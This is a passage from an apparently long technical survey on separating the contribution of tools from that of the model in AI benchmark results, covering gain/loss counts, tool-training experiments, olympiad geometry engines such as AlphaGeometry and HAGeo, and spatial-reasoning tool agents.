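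Counting this way also reveals changes that cancel out. In *VisualNeedle*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 300 questions about tiny details in crowded images. With a cropping tool, Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 129 correct answers and lost 15, while GPT-5.4 gained 75 and lost 20. In *AlphaDiana*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the open-weight model Qwen3.5-27B in three agent harnesses on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions. In each harness, the model solved 8 to 13 questions that it had missed without tools and failed on 18 to 36 that it had answered correctly without them. A gap close to zero, like the −0.3 that Anthropic measured on GDP.pdf, could come from almost no changes or from many in each direction.

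A question that a model loses when given tools may be one it had only guessed correctly without them. In *PHREEQC-MCQ-200*, Zhang, Qomi and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind the GSM8K experiment, gave models a water chemistry simulator and 200 four-option questions. The models gained far more correct answers than they lost, but they lost between 10 and 32 that had been correct without tools. The paper treats these losses as regressions caused by tool use.

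GPT-5.2's results make that reading doubtful. Without the simulator, it answered 55 questions correctly, when blind guessing would get about 50. With the simulator, it answered 54% of all the questions correctly but got 24 of the original 55 wrong. If those 55 had been lucky guesses, we would expect it to get 46% of them wrong, or about 25. The same calculation for Claude Opus 4.6 gives 14, which matches the observed number. The simulator may still have caused some of these errors, but chance alone could explain the counts. An evaluator can estimate the share due to chance by running the tool-free test twice and counting how many answers change.

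### What a model learns when it trains with a tool

Ma and colleagues developed their method to study training. They used reinforcement learning to train two small vision-language models, Qwen2.5-VL (7 billion parameters) and Qwen3-VL (8 billion), with the cropping tool available and a reward only for correct final answers. Only Qwen3-VL had trained with the tool before. At regular intervals, the researchers tested both models with and without the tool on six sets of questions about high-resolution images.

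| Model | Tool-free accuracy | Tool-available accuracy | Tool gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 48.36% → 63.36% | 41.93% → 65.35% | −6.43 → +1.99 |
| Qwen3-VL | 52.99% → 69.31% | 61.24% → 74.23% | +8.25 → +4.92 |

A change in tool-available accuracy equals the change in tool-free accuracy plus the change in the gap between the two. In percentage points, this is 23.42 = 15.00 + 8.42 for Qwen2.5-VL and 12.99 = 16.32 − 3.33 for Qwen3-VL. The models had mostly become better at answering the questions without the tool, and Qwen3-VL's advantage from the tool had shrunk. A developer who published only the scores with tools might attribute the full gains to learning to use the tool.

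The paper summarises training in one number, the share of total drift that the tool accounts for. Drift is the movement of a score away from its starting value, added up over training. The tool-induced share was 0.30 for Qwen2.5-VL and 0.22 for Qwen3-VL, with 95% confidence intervals of roughly 0.20 to 0.41 and 0.10 to 0.31. These shares ignore whether the drift was positive or negative, so 0.22 does not mean that the tool supplied 22% of Qwen3-VL's improvement, and the tool-induced part was in fact negative for that model.

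The models' unaided performance might still have improved because they practised with the tool, so the researchers repeated the training without it. Both models finished within one point of the tool-free accuracy they had reached by training with the tool, so ordinary practice on the questions was enough to produce the improvement.

The models mostly learned to keep the tool from causing errors. When Qwen2.5-VL called the tool on questions it could answer alone, its error rate fell from 39.8% before training to 4.4% afterwards. When it called the tool on questions it could not answer alone, its success rate rose only from 9.7% to 13.2%, and Qwen3-VL's fell from 41.1% to 36.6%. Ma and colleagues conclude that the models learned to coexist safely with the tool rather than master it.

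The paper qualifies that conclusion. The questions that a model still fails after training are harder on average than those it failed at the start. On the fixed set of questions that the models had failed before training, success with the tool rose substantially. The lack of progress concerns the harder questions that remained, and the models did have room to improve on those. The researchers read 199 of Qwen2.5-VL's persistent failures. The model made no call in 100 of them, and it should have made one in 82 of those. In the other 99, it cropped the wrong region 52 times and answered wrongly with the right region in view 37 times. A small bonus for correct answers that used the tool made Qwen2.5-VL call it more, which increased both the gains and the losses.

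### Which baseline?

All these results measure the tool's effect against the score of a model that has no tools and no description of any. This comparison arguably changes two things at once, the prompt and the chance to use the tool. An evaluator could keep the prompt the same by showing the tool's description in both runs and forbidding the model to use the tool in one.

Ma and colleagues tried this before training and argue against it. Forbidding the tool lowered average accuracy below the tool-free score, from 48.4% to 42.6% for Qwen2.5-VL and from 53.0% to 40.0% for Qwen3-VL. With the tool, Qwen3-VL scored 61.2%. That is a gain of 8.2 points over the tool-free score but 21.2 over the forbidden-tool score, and the additional 13 points are only recovery from a restriction that nobody would impose in practice. The ban seems to have harmed Qwen3-VL more than the description did. When that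 model was free to call the tool and chose not to, it lost correct answers on only about 1% of the questions.

In other models, a tool's description alone can greatly reduce accuracy. Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Get in the Way*, asked six models 500 easy questions, each with and without a related tool that could not help answer it. The models were free to ignore the tool. Correct answers fell from 98.2% to 63.5% overall, and from 99.4% to 23.4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which called the tool in only 7.8% of cases. That model could identify an anemometer when it had no tools, but replied that it could only provide weather information when it was offered a weather lookup. Adding one sentence about the tool's scope to the system prompt raised its score to 64.4%. This loss occurs in ordinary use, unlike the loss from a ban, so it counts towards the tool gap as schema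 harm.

The objection to an artificial baseline also applies to the empty-call condition in *Are Tools All We Need?*, because a calculator that never works is about as unnatural as one the model may not use. Let *k* be the number of points that GPT-4.1-mini lost on GSM8K only because the calculator was broken. The real loss from calling is then 37.92 − *k* points, and the real gain from the calculator is 27.76 − *k*. The *k* cancels when the two are combined, so it doesn't affect the net loss of 14.12 points or the loss of 10.16 points between the format-only condition and the working calculator.

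This limits how far off the split can be. If correct arithmetic did not lower the model's score, the calling procedure lowered it by at least 10.16 points and at most 37.92. Even the lower figure is a large loss on grade-school problems. However, the prompt used here banned mental arithmetic, and a better prompt might avoid much of the loss.

A better experiment would give the model a working tool in both conditions. Zhang, Chundur and colleagues (2026) did this with the water-chemistry simulator in *Same Simulation, Different Evidence*. They stopped GPT-5.2 just after its first successful simulation and let it continue in two ways. The harness either pasted the simulator's report into the context or saved it as a file and gave the model a table of contents. Accuracy was 71.2% with the pasted report and 61.8% with the file, a loss of 9.4 points (95% interval 4.6 to 14.5). Both versions started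 from the same simulation, so only the delivery of the result can explain the difference.

The tool logs show how accuracy fell. GPT-5.2 often left the report unopened and read a file that it had defined itself, which gave the same result to more digits. In one question the report gives a pH of 2.751 and the longer file gives 2.75065. Models tended to cut the longer number to 2.750, which was one of the wrong options. An instruction to round correctly didn't help, but a one-sentence instruction to answer from the report restored GPT-5.2's accuracy to the level it reached with pasted reports. This loss from the calling procedure was therefore due to one detail of the harness. The experiment covers only how results reach the model, not losses from deciding on a call or writing one.

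### From small models to frontier models

GPT-4.1-mini, Qwen3-4B and the two vision models are small or old by the standards of late 2026, and the losses measured on them vary too much between models to apply directly to others. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (2026) compared two call formats, JSON (a structured text format) and program code, in 14 models. Three GPT-5.6 models scored between 4.2 and 10.6 points higher with code than with JSON, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4-mini scored between 19.7 and 26.9 points lower, so the same format can help some of a company's models and hurt others.

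*Same Simulation, Different Evidence* also found no detectable net loss from delivering results as files in some stronger models, namely Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Despite showing no net loss, GPT-5.4 still left the report unopened in about four runs out of ten and made the same truncation errors.

The size of the gain depends on the task at least as much as on the model. GPT-4.1-mini solves more than 90% of the GSM8K problems alone, so a calculator can add less than 10 percentage points. *MathConstraint* (2026) uses combinatorial puzzles that suit a computer search. With Python, Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 18.5% to 70.5% and GPT-5.5 from 66.9% to 80.9%. Sonnet 4.6 could have solved at most 26% of its Python-solved puzzles without Python, so most of them were new successes, even if the calling procedure made it fail on others.

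Chen and colleagues ran something close to the empty-call test on stronger models, letting them call the cropping tool but replacing every returned crop with a black image. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 16.33% without tools, 12.00% with black crops and 56.00% with real ones. Calling the tool therefore lowered its score by 4.33 points, and receiving real crops raised it by 44.00. For GPT-5.4, the loss was 6.00 points and the gain 22.89. A black image is as artificial as a broken calculator, so these losses probably overstate how much calling the tool lowers scores. They are still small compared with the gains, the reverse of the GSM8K result.

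Unneeded tools can still make recent models less accurate. Zhou and colleagues removed the tool descriptions and related instructions from an agent harness running Kimi-K2.6, a large open-weight model, on the 30 problems of AIME 2026. The model's correct attempts rose from 104 to 116 out of 120, although the number of problems it solved at least once fell from 30 to 29.

None of these studies tested Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, and the scores that developers publish with and without tools give only the net gap. A developer that has measured both scores could publish the four counts of the split beside the gap without further runs, because it already has the answers to every question and a log of the calls.

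## In olympiad geometry, how much of the work does the tool do?

The experiments so far kept the model and removed or disabled the tool. In olympiad geometry, researchers can also do the reverse, because the tool can find proofs on its own. They can replace the model with something trivial, such as a random choice, and count how many problems the system still solves.

The best-known system of this kind is Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry. Trinh, Wu and colleagues (2024) reported in *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* that it solved 25 of 30 geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading mathematics contest for school students, which is close to what an average gold medallist solves.

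### A model that adds points and an engine that deduces

AlphaGeometry consists of a small language model and a geometry deduction engine. One half of the engine, the deductive database, holds rules such as "if M is the midpoint of AB, then AM = MB" and applies them to every combination of points. The other half, algebraic reasoning, handles long chains of equal angles, ratios and lengths by turning them into linear equations. If *s*(AB) is the direction of the line AB, then ∠ABC = ∠XYZ becomes *s*(AB) − *s*(BC) = *s*(XY) − *s*(YZ), and the engine makes ratios linear by taking logarithms. The two halves exchange new facts until neither can derive any more, which usually takes a few seconds to a few minutes.

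The engine never adds a point to the figure, but many olympiad proofs need an extra point, and there are infinitely many to choose from. When the engine gets stuck, the language model takes the problem and proposes a construction, and the engine starts again with the larger figure. The model has 151 million parameters, which is very small by current standards. Its skill also came from the tool, because it was trained on no human proofs, only on 100 million theorems that a deduction engine had derived from random figures.

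Take a triangle ABC in which AB = AC. The task is to prove that the angles at B and C are equal. AlphaGeometry's engine finds no proof from the given facts alone, so the model proposes D, the midpoint of BC. The proof then runs as follows:

1. BD = DC, because D is the midpoint.
2. AB = AC, and the triangles ABD and ACD share the side AD, so all three pairs of sides are equal and the triangles are congruent.
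3. Therefore ∠ABD = ∠ACD.
4. D lies on BC, so these are the angles of the original triangle at B and C.

The model supplied one line, which added point D, and the engine did the rest, but there was no proof without that line. The difficulty of finding the line is therefore a better measure of the model's contribution than the number of lines it wrote. A triangle has only a few obvious points to add, so a program that tried them at random would soon find D.

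Whether a proof needs an extra point also depends on the tool. Wu's method, which Wu Wen-Tsün published in 1978, works with coordinates. Put B at (0, 0), C at (*c*, 0) and A at (*x*, *y*). The condition AB = AC becomes *h* = *c*(2*x* − *c*) = 0, and the equality of the angles at B and C becomes *g* = *y*(*c* − 2*x*) = 0. Since *c* · *g* = −*y* · *h*, the conclusion follows from the condition whenever B and C are different points (*c* ≠ 0). Wu's method does this kind of elimination mechanically for much larger systems of equations. Nobody has to think of an extra point, but the output is algebra that most people would find tedious to read.

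### Removing the model

Trinh and colleagues tested AlphaGeometry's engine without its trained model. The engine solved 14 of the 30 problems alone, 15 with points proposed by GPT-4, and 18 with points from human-written rules. The rules had a comparable amount of computing time, so on this evidence the engine solved seven more problems with the trained model, 25 in total, than with the best available substitute.

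Later work found much stronger substitutes. In *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists*, Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) ran Wu's method on a laptop and solved 15 problems, 14 of them within five seconds. Trinh and colleagues had credited the method with ten. AlphaGeometry had failed to solve two of the 15.

Duan, Liang and colleagues then built their own engine, which solved 25 problems when they added points at random (*Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions*, 2025). Their full system, HAGeo, chooses points by simple rules and solved 28. It draws the figure with numerical coordinates and looks for coincidences, such as three lines that meet at one point or a midpoint that lies on a circle. Each attempt adds a handful of such points and runs the engine again. The rules in the AlphaGeometry comparison were fixed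 templates, such as adding the midpoint of AD whenever the figure already contains the midpoints of AB and CD.

| System | Source of added points | Solved, of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGeometry's engine | None | 14 |
| AlphaGeometry's engine | GPT-4 | 15 |
| Wu's method | None | 15 |
| AlphaGeometry's engine | Fixed templates | 18 |
| AlphaGeometry's engine and Wu's method | None | 21 |
| HAGeo's engine | Random | 25 |
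| AlphaGeometry | Trained language model | 25 (24 after correction) |
| HAGeo | Rules based on coincidences | 28 |

The correction concerns Problem 1 of the 2020 IMO. Duan and colleagues found that step 9 of AlphaGeometry's published proof assumes that three points lie on one line, which the earlier steps do not prove. Errors in an engine's code can make its proofs invalid, and Duan and colleagues had an IMO gold medallist check their own system's proofs by hand.

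### Is the comparison fair?

HAGeo tested random points with a different engine from AlphaGeometry's, so its results don't show that AlphaGeometry's model is no better than random choice. HAGeo's engine takes 1.75 seconds on an average problem, while AlphaGeometry's takes 42.77. It can also discover that two points with different names are the same point, which AlphaGeometry's engine cannot. Some of the rise from 18 to 25 or 28 must come from these improvements. Separating their effect from that of the choice of points would require running AlphaGeometry's model with HAGeo's engine.

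HAGeo clearly won with less hardware than AlphaGeometry. At full strength, AlphaGeometry considers up to 16,384 constructions in each of 16 rounds, using four GPUs per problem and a shared pool of 10,000 CPUs. HAGeo made at most 4,096 attempts per problem on a single 64-core machine. The two counts are not quite comparable, since HAGeo adds several points in one attempt and AlphaGeometry's model adds them one at a time.

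The test is also weak. It has only 30 problems, so the difference between solving 24 and 25 isn't meaningful. Most of the problems are also fairly easy for an olympiad, with an average difficulty of 2.85 on a scale from 1 to 7. Duan and colleagues therefore assembled HAGeo-409, a set of 409 problems with an average difficulty of 3.47, and ran all the methods on the same machine.

| Difficulty | Problems | AlphaGeometry | Random, 2,048 attempts | HAGeo, 2,048 attempts | HAGeo, 8,192 attempts |
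|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 161 | 118 | 127 | 141 | 149 |
| 3–4 | 112 | 44 | 62 | 87 | 93 |
| 4–5 | 71 | 13 | 13 | 29 | 36 |
| 5–6 | 43 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| 6–7 | 22 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| All | 409 | 177 | 204 | 263 | 287 |

Random points again do at least as well as the model. I would not put much weight on the 27-problem margin, though.

AlphaGeometry ran with a much narrower search than in its original test so that it would fit the machine. Trinh and colleagues had found that a similar cut lowered its score on the IMO problems from 25 to 21. In *GenesisGeo*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran AlphaGeometry on nearly the same 409 problems with different search settings and a one-hour limit, and it solved 112, a difference of 65 problems due to the setup alone.

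The comparison between random points and HAGeo's rules is cleaner because both used the same engine. With the rules, the engine solved 263 problems using 2,048 attempts. With random points, it solved only 218, even using 8,192 attempts. Choosing good points therefore takes skill, but a page of written rules captures a good deal of it. The rules helped less on the hardest problems, where the engine solved only nine of the 65 rated 5 or above.

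### AlphaGeometry2

*Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) gave AlphaGeometry's successor a fuller test, using all the IMO geometry problems from 2000 to 2024, which make 50 problems when formalized. AlphaGeometry2 solved 42 (84%), compared with 27 (54%) for the original. Almost every part of the system had changed. The formal language covered more problems, the new engine ran over 300 times faster, larger models based on Google's Gemini proposed the points, and several searches ran side by side and shared the facts they proved.

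The engine alone solved 16 of the 50 problems, and the other 26 that the system solved needed added points. When the models gave only their single most likely proposal, with no search, the system solved two of those 26. With 32 varied proposals, it solved nine. The models made useful points common enough for a large search to find them, and the engine had to test each candidate.

A construction that surprises experts can still be easy for a program to find. Chervonyi and colleagues report that geometry experts saw "superhuman creativity" in many of AlphaGeometry2's solutions. One of their examples is the geometry problem of IMO 2024, where AlphaGeometry2 added the foot of the perpendicular from A to the bisector of angle B. HAGeo solved the same problem in under 20 seconds without a model. The added point always lies on the line through the midpoints of AB and AC, and one of HAGeo's rules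 searches for this kind of coincidence.

### The substitute-model test

The same comparison works for other tools. An evaluator runs the tool alone, then with a trivial substitute for the model, then with the model itself, keeping the problems and limits the same. The gain from the substitute shows how much of the score needs no trained model. Whatever the model adds beyond that is the part to explain.

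Zhu and colleagues came close to a controlled comparison by testing their own engine alone, with HAGeo-style rules, and with a 2-billion-parameter model trained on text and diagrams.

| Engine and problem set | Engine alone | With rules | With trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGeometry, 30 IMO problems | 14 | 18 | 25 |
| GenesisGeo, 30 IMO problems | 16 | 26 | 29 |
| GenesisGeo, 95 IMO problems | 2 | 59 | 63 |
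| GenesisGeo, HAGeo-409 | 103 | 270 | 278 |

On HAGeo-409, the model raised the engine's score by 175 problems and the rules by 167. A version of the model trained only on text did no better than the rules on either of the two larger sets. The rules had a search budget of 8,192 engine runs, while the model had a branching search, so differences of a few problems could be due to the budgets. Even so, the model seems unlikely to deserve most of the credit for the 278.

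The first row of the table shows how much the result depends on what replaces the model. In 2024, AlphaGeometry solved seven more problems with its model than with fixed templates in the model's place. That gap might have been much smaller with a better engine and better rules. A low score for one substitute is weak evidence that a task needs a model, because somebody may later write a better substitute.

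A high score from a system without a model shows that the problems can be solved without one, but not how the model solved them. A model might find in ten tries a point that random search finds in 4,000, and the final scores would be equal. Evaluators can detect this difference by plotting the score against the number of engine runs. For AlphaGeometry2, the natural comparison would be random points with 32 attempts on the same 26 problems.

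General-purpose models did poorly at this job. The engine solved one more problem with GPT-4 than it did alone, a smaller gain than it got from the templates. In *Euclid-Omni* (2026), GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash brought only modest gains, mostly on problems that needed at most one added point. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on 100,000 suitable problems reached 22 of 30. All three general-purpose models are now old, so newer ones may well do better.

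The test is easiest to run when the model has one narrow task. The agent in *Achieving Olympiad-Level Geometry Large Language Model Agent via Complexity Boosting Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes intermediate statements as well as points, and revises its plan after each result from the engine, so random points would replace only part of what it does. In other fields the substitute can be a fixed script. For the Delaunay triangulation task described earlier, the script would just pass every set of points to the library function.

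### The work that people did

These engines all need problems written in code, not English. The isosceles triangle problem, for example, is given to AlphaGeometry2 as a line of code that ends in `eqangle b a b c c b c a`, which means that the two angles are equal. Someone has to write that line, and doing so for a real olympiad problem takes some thought.

Duan and colleagues asked GPT-4o to translate competition problems into their formal language. Fewer than 20% of the translations worked without human correction and passed a numerical check. People corrected the rest when the language could express the problem. Chervonyi and colleagues had more success with Gemini, which translated 33 of 44 problems after people had translated several dozen examples for it to imitate. Sinha and colleagues translated their problems by hand and had to leave out four, which count as failures in the score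 of 15.

A translator can also make a problem easier. Problem 6 of 2008 starts from a quadrilateral and a circle that touches the lines through its four sides. The formal version starts from four points on the circle and builds the quadrilateral from the tangents there, so the figure already includes the circle's centre and the points of contact. In Problem 1 of 2004, the contestant must show that a point lies between B and C, but AlphaGeometry only has to show that it lies on the line BC. People also selected the 30 problems, which are those that the original formal language could express. This is partly why AlphaGeometry solves 83% of them but only 54% of the fuller set.

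### Frontier models without an engine

General-purpose models have since learned to solve such problems without an engine or a translator. Chervonyi and colleagues list a score of zero for OpenAI's o1 on their 50 problems. Chen (2026) reports in *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* that months later, at IMO 2025, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each earned 35 of 42 points. They missed only Problem 6, which was combinatorics, so they solved that year's geometry problem. In July 2026, a model from the Chinese company RedNote scored full marks.

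Cline's *DeepSeek wins IMO gold on 12 cents* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 42 out of 42 on the 2026 IMO problems. The only tool in Cline's tests was for submitting the solution, and the testers checked the traces for web browsing. Olympiad geometry therefore no longer requires a deduction engine.

Most of the evidence on how models solve geometry problems comes from 2025, and it suggests that they tend to use coordinates. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities* describes a 2025 AIME problem about the area of a seven-sided figure. A person can notice that pieces of the figure match pieces of a triangle in area, which leaves only the triangle's area to find. Every frontier model that Epoch AI examined instead got the right answer by assigning coordinates to the corners and applying the shoelace formula, which gives a polygon's area from those coordinates. Grok 4 also used coordinates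 in all ten of its attempts to describe the solid formed by gluing two tetrahedra together, and six of them were correct.

Those questions require an answer but no proof, so they are an imperfect guide to the IMO. The perfect scores of 2026 don't settle the question either, because graders give full marks to a complete proof by either route. A proof by coordinates is sound reasoning if the algebra is right, and many human contestants use one. But it is weak evidence of geometric insight, since Wu's method solves half of the 30 problems by algebra alone.

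For the strongest models, the IMO is also no longer useful for measuring what a geometry engine adds, because no tool can raise a score of 42 out of 42. An evaluator would need to find problems that the models still fail without help, and check that random points and simple rules fail on them too.

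## Do geometric tools improve a model's spatial reasoning about images?

A geometry engine derives its results from fixed rules, but tools that analyse photographs return estimates. If a model using these tools answers a question about a room incorrectly, the tool may have measured badly, or the model may have drawn the wrong conclusion from good measurements. A correct answer is also ambiguous, because the model may have reasoned well about the room, or a tool may have returned a number that was enough to answer the question.

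### What the tools return

In *SpatialCLI*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave vision-language models, which take images as well as text, four tools that run on specialist vision models. Positions in the image range from 0 to 999 in each direction.

| Tool | Request | Return | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | "red mug" | A box around each match, and the centre of the box | May miss an object or box the wrong one |
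| Segmentation | "red mug" | An outline of each match, with at most 16 corners per connected part | Ignores holes, and the centre point it gives may lie off the object |
| Depth | One or more points | Distance in metres, measured straight ahead from the camera | An estimate from one image, read from a single pixel |
| Pose | An object, or "camera motion" between images | The direction the object faces, or the directions in which the camera moved and turned | Gives directions only, without distances or exact angles |

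*SpatialClaw* (Cho, Hachiuma and colleagues, 2026) also used a 3D reconstruction tool. From one or more images, the tool estimates the depth and 3D position of every pixel, along with the camera's position and lens properties.

### From photograph to answer

Suppose a model must decide whether the chair or the lamp in a photograph is nearer the door. It uses the location tool to draw a box around each of the three objects, then sends the centres of the boxes to the depth tool. The tool outputs below are invented, and each object's sideways position is calculated from them.

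| Object | Horizontal position in the image | Depth | Sideways position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door | 900 | 4.0 m | 2.0 m right |
| Chair | 400 | 4.0 m | 0.5 m left |
| Lamp | 820 | 2.5 m | 1.0 m right |

The sideways position is (*u* − 500) × depth / 800, where *u* is the horizontal position in the image, 500 is the middle of the image and 800 is the focal length on the same scale. If we ignore height, Pythagoras' theorem gives a distance from the door of 2.5 metres for the chair and 1.8 metres for the lamp, so the lamp is nearer.

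Any step can introduce an error. The location tool may box a cupboard instead of the door, and the focal length is usually an estimate. If the door is open, the centre of its box may show the far wall of the next room, so the depth tool may return 9.0 metres. The same formula then places the door 7.1 metres from the chair and 7.4 metres from the lamp. The model calculates correctly but answers "the chair" because of a perception error, meaning a wrong fact about the scene.

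A model can also answer "the chair" when all the tool outputs are correct. It might compare depths, find that the door and the chair are both at 4.0 metres, and fail to account for depth being distance from the camera. This is a reasoning error, a wrong inference from correct facts. A grader sees the same answer in both cases, but the tool log contains a wrong number only in the first.

Zhou and colleagues describe a case where a tool corrected a perceptual error by Qwen3.5-397B, a large open-weight model. Part of the question was which of two waste bins was closer to the camera. Without tools, the model chose the beige one because of its apparent size and position. With tools, it measured 0.928 metres to the beige bin and 0.776 metres to the blue one, and changed its answer. It had already worked out correctly which way the camera turned between the two images, so it lacked only the distance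 measurements.

### The same tools with different models

Li, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Perceive, Interact, Reason*, gave several models the same 18 tools and tested them on six sets of questions about routes on maps, subway networks and small details in crowded images. The tools read text, find and outline objects, crop the image and draw on it, but do not measure depth or pose. With the tools, GPT-5 scored higher than it did without them, but several models from the open-weight Qwen3-VL family scored lower.

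To find out why, the researchers classified the Qwen models' failures on 300 questions that GPT-5 had solved with tools. The percentages below are shares of each model's failures.

| Qwen3-VL model, by number of parameters | Failures, of 300 | Missed calls | Tool-induced errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 296 | 55.9% | 31.1% |
| 4 billion | 176 | 71.6% | 25.0% |
| 8 billion | 166 | 59.0% | 30.7% |
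| 30 billion | 172 | 68.6% | 30.8% |
| 235 billion | 133 | 38.3% | 60.9% |

Badly formatted calls caused at most 2.3% of any model's failures. Missed calls, where the model skipped a tool it needed, fell from about 118 in the second-largest model to about 51 in the largest. Tool-induced errors, where a tool's output misled the model, rose from about 53 to about 81. The largest model seems to have been better at deciding to use a tool than at handling the result.

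Missed tool calls are failures of judgement. Tool-induced errors are harder to attribute, because they include both wrong outputs and correct outputs that the model misread. GPT-5 solved all 300 questions with the same tools, so the tools were good enough to reach each answer in at least one way. However, GPT-5 may have made different calls, and questions it got wrong might show a different mix of failures.

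### Perception tools, code and helper functions

SpatialClaw, a system by Cho and colleagues, lets a model write Python in small steps. It keeps each step's results in memory, so the model can look at a mask or a depth map before deciding what to calculate next. To measure what each part of the system contributes, Cho and colleagues removed parts and tested it with a 26-billion-parameter version of Google's open-weight Gemma 4 on 15 benchmarks.

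| Version | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full system | 56.9% |
| Without helper functions | 56.4% |
| Without perception tools | 51.4% |
| Model without any tools | 48.7% |

The helper functions, ready-made code for tasks like combining masks and measuring angles, added only half a point. The model could write most of that code itself. Removing segmentation and reconstruction eliminated 5.5 of the 8.2 points the system had gained, so on average about two-thirds of the gain depended on measurements from these perception tools.

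The remaining 2.7 points came from a system that could calculate but had no specialist vision models to measure the scene. Cho and colleagues attribute this gain to the way the model acts through code. That system also had more turns than the tool-free model, so some of the gain may come from working longer.

The share of the gain that requires perception tools varies a lot between benchmarks. On DSI-Bench, which tests understanding of motion in videos, the model scored 43.6% alone, 48.8% with the system but no perception tools, and 61.0% with the full system, so most of the gain required those tools. On SPBench, a set of single-image questions, the corresponding scores were 47.0%, 58.4% and 65.2%, so more than half of the gain remained without them.

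Cho and colleagues also kept the tools constant and varied how the model used them, this time testing the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 on 20 benchmarks. The model averaged 53.4% without tools, 55.2% when it had to write one complete program before seeing any result, 56.7% when it called tools through fixed commands, and 59.9% with SpatialClaw. The same perception tools therefore added between 1.8 and 6.5 points. SpatialClaw beat both alternatives on 16 of the 20.

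Earlier agents often scored lower than the same model without tools. With the same Gemma model, pySpatial averaged 47.8% and SpaceTools 48.7%, compared with 53.4% for the model alone. A third agent, VADAR, worked only with single images and scored below the model alone on all four benchmarks it could run on. Agents did improve results in some cases. On MindCube, which asks about scenes photographed from several viewpoints, pySpatial scored 67.1% and the model alone 57.5%.

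The makers of a competing system ran these tests, and they used a model that the older systems were not designed for. SpaceTools, for example, is designed for a model trained to use it. But Zhou and colleagues found similarly uneven results with another small model. SpaceTools' tools raised that model's average score from 35.7% to 44.0%, largely because it got better at judging depth and tracing paths, while the tools from another system, AlloSpatial, lowered the average to 34.7%.

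Even a strong model can organise its tool calls badly. In *Self-Evolving Neuro-Symbolic Skills for Tool-Augmented Spatial Reasoning*, Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe agents that run Python before any tool has located the objects, so the program has no coordinates to work on. They compared seven methods of organising GPT-5.4's tool use, and accuracy on MindCube ranged from 49.5% to 71.5%. Differences in the tools may explain some of that range. The best method also learned from the correct answers, which the researchers revealed after each prediction.

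### Moving the ability from the tool to the model

SpatialCLI shows that training can teach a model to do some of what its tools do. Qwen3-VL-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, scored 29.3% on MindCube without tools and 47.2% with them. After training, it scored 73.8% without tools and 84.6% with them.

Training the 8-billion-parameter model took three stages. The model first imitated about 2,000 successful runs in which a much larger model used the tools. It then practised on about 10,000 tasks, with reinforcement learning rewarding good final answers. Finally, the researchers collected about 42,000 of the trained model's own successful runs and had the larger model rewrite them as ordinary prose, turning a depth tool's output into a statement such as "the chair is about 2.4 metres away". The smaller model learned to write this prose and the answer without calling any tools, and also practised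 on the original runs so that it wouldn't forget how to use the tools.

The scores on SpatialCLI-Bench, the team's own set of 516 questions, show what each step changed.

| Stage of training | Without tools | With tools | Tool gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 35.3% | 66.5% | +31.2 |
| After learning to use tools | 40.1% | 91.3% | +51.2 |
| After learning from the rewritten runs | 72.7% | 91.3% | +18.6 |

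The score with tools was 91.3% both before and after the last stage, while the score without them rose by 32.6 points. The gap between the two scores therefore shrank as the model improved, which also happened with Qwen3-VL in the training experiment with the cropping tool.

Reinforcement learning without tools brought the model to only 52.7% on the same questions, so the model learned something from the rewritten runs that it did not learn from practising on answers. Part of the 20-point difference may come from the larger model, which wrote the prose and could see the images. The benchmark also favours the tools, because every correct answer had to agree with the specialist vision models' output. Two graduate students then answered the questions independently, and the researchers kept only those on which everyone agreed.

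The MindCube result needs a similar qualification because the training tasks included 10,000 from MindCube's own training set, although the researchers report no overlap with the test questions or images. The tool-free score rose by 44.5 points on MindCube, but by only 8.1 and 6.5 points on two sets of questions about camera motion and camera positions from a benchmark that contributed no training tasks. The small model beat GPT-5.6 Sol on MindCube but, without tools, scored well below it on both of the other sets.

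Li and colleagues got a mixed result from a similar experiment, in which they trained a Qwen3-VL model of the same size to use their 18 tools and then took the tools away.

| Test | Before training, no tools | After training, with tools | After training, tools removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReasonMap (subway routes) | 12.3% | 27.1% | 26.6% |
| Visual Probing, hard (small details) | 26.6% | 44.3% | 25.5% |
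| Average of all six tests | 44.1% | 54.1% | 44.4% |

The model kept nearly all of its gain on the subway maps but lost its entire gain on the small details. Practice on the questions is unlikely to explain the subway map result, because a version trained entirely without tools scored only 13.7%. One plausible reason for the difference is that the model can learn a procedure for planning a route, but can get the visual detail only from an enlarged crop.

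Spatial reasoning ability can be in the tool, the model, or both, and training can change how much each contributes. To find out what the trained model can do on its own, an evaluator has to test it without the tools.

### Adding tools and planning in layers

In *Google Earth AI Geospatial Reasoning Agent*, Slonim, Slobodkin and colleagues (2026) added one layer at a time to the same model. Their system answers questions about places on Earth using satellite data, maps, weather records and population statistics. The table gives scores from 0 to 100 on 76 expert problems, such as how the area covered by buildings in Buenos Aires compares with the available land, and on CBGB, a set of 44 questions with numerical answers.

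| Configuration | Expert problems, Gemini 3.8 Flash | Expert problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro | CBGB, Gemini 3.8 Flash | CBGB, Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 0.0 | 0.0 | 12.9 | 14.4 |
| With basic tools | 3.3 | 2.3 | 19.7 | 13.6 |
| With specialist tools | 52.2 | 50.8 | 87.9 | 84.8 |
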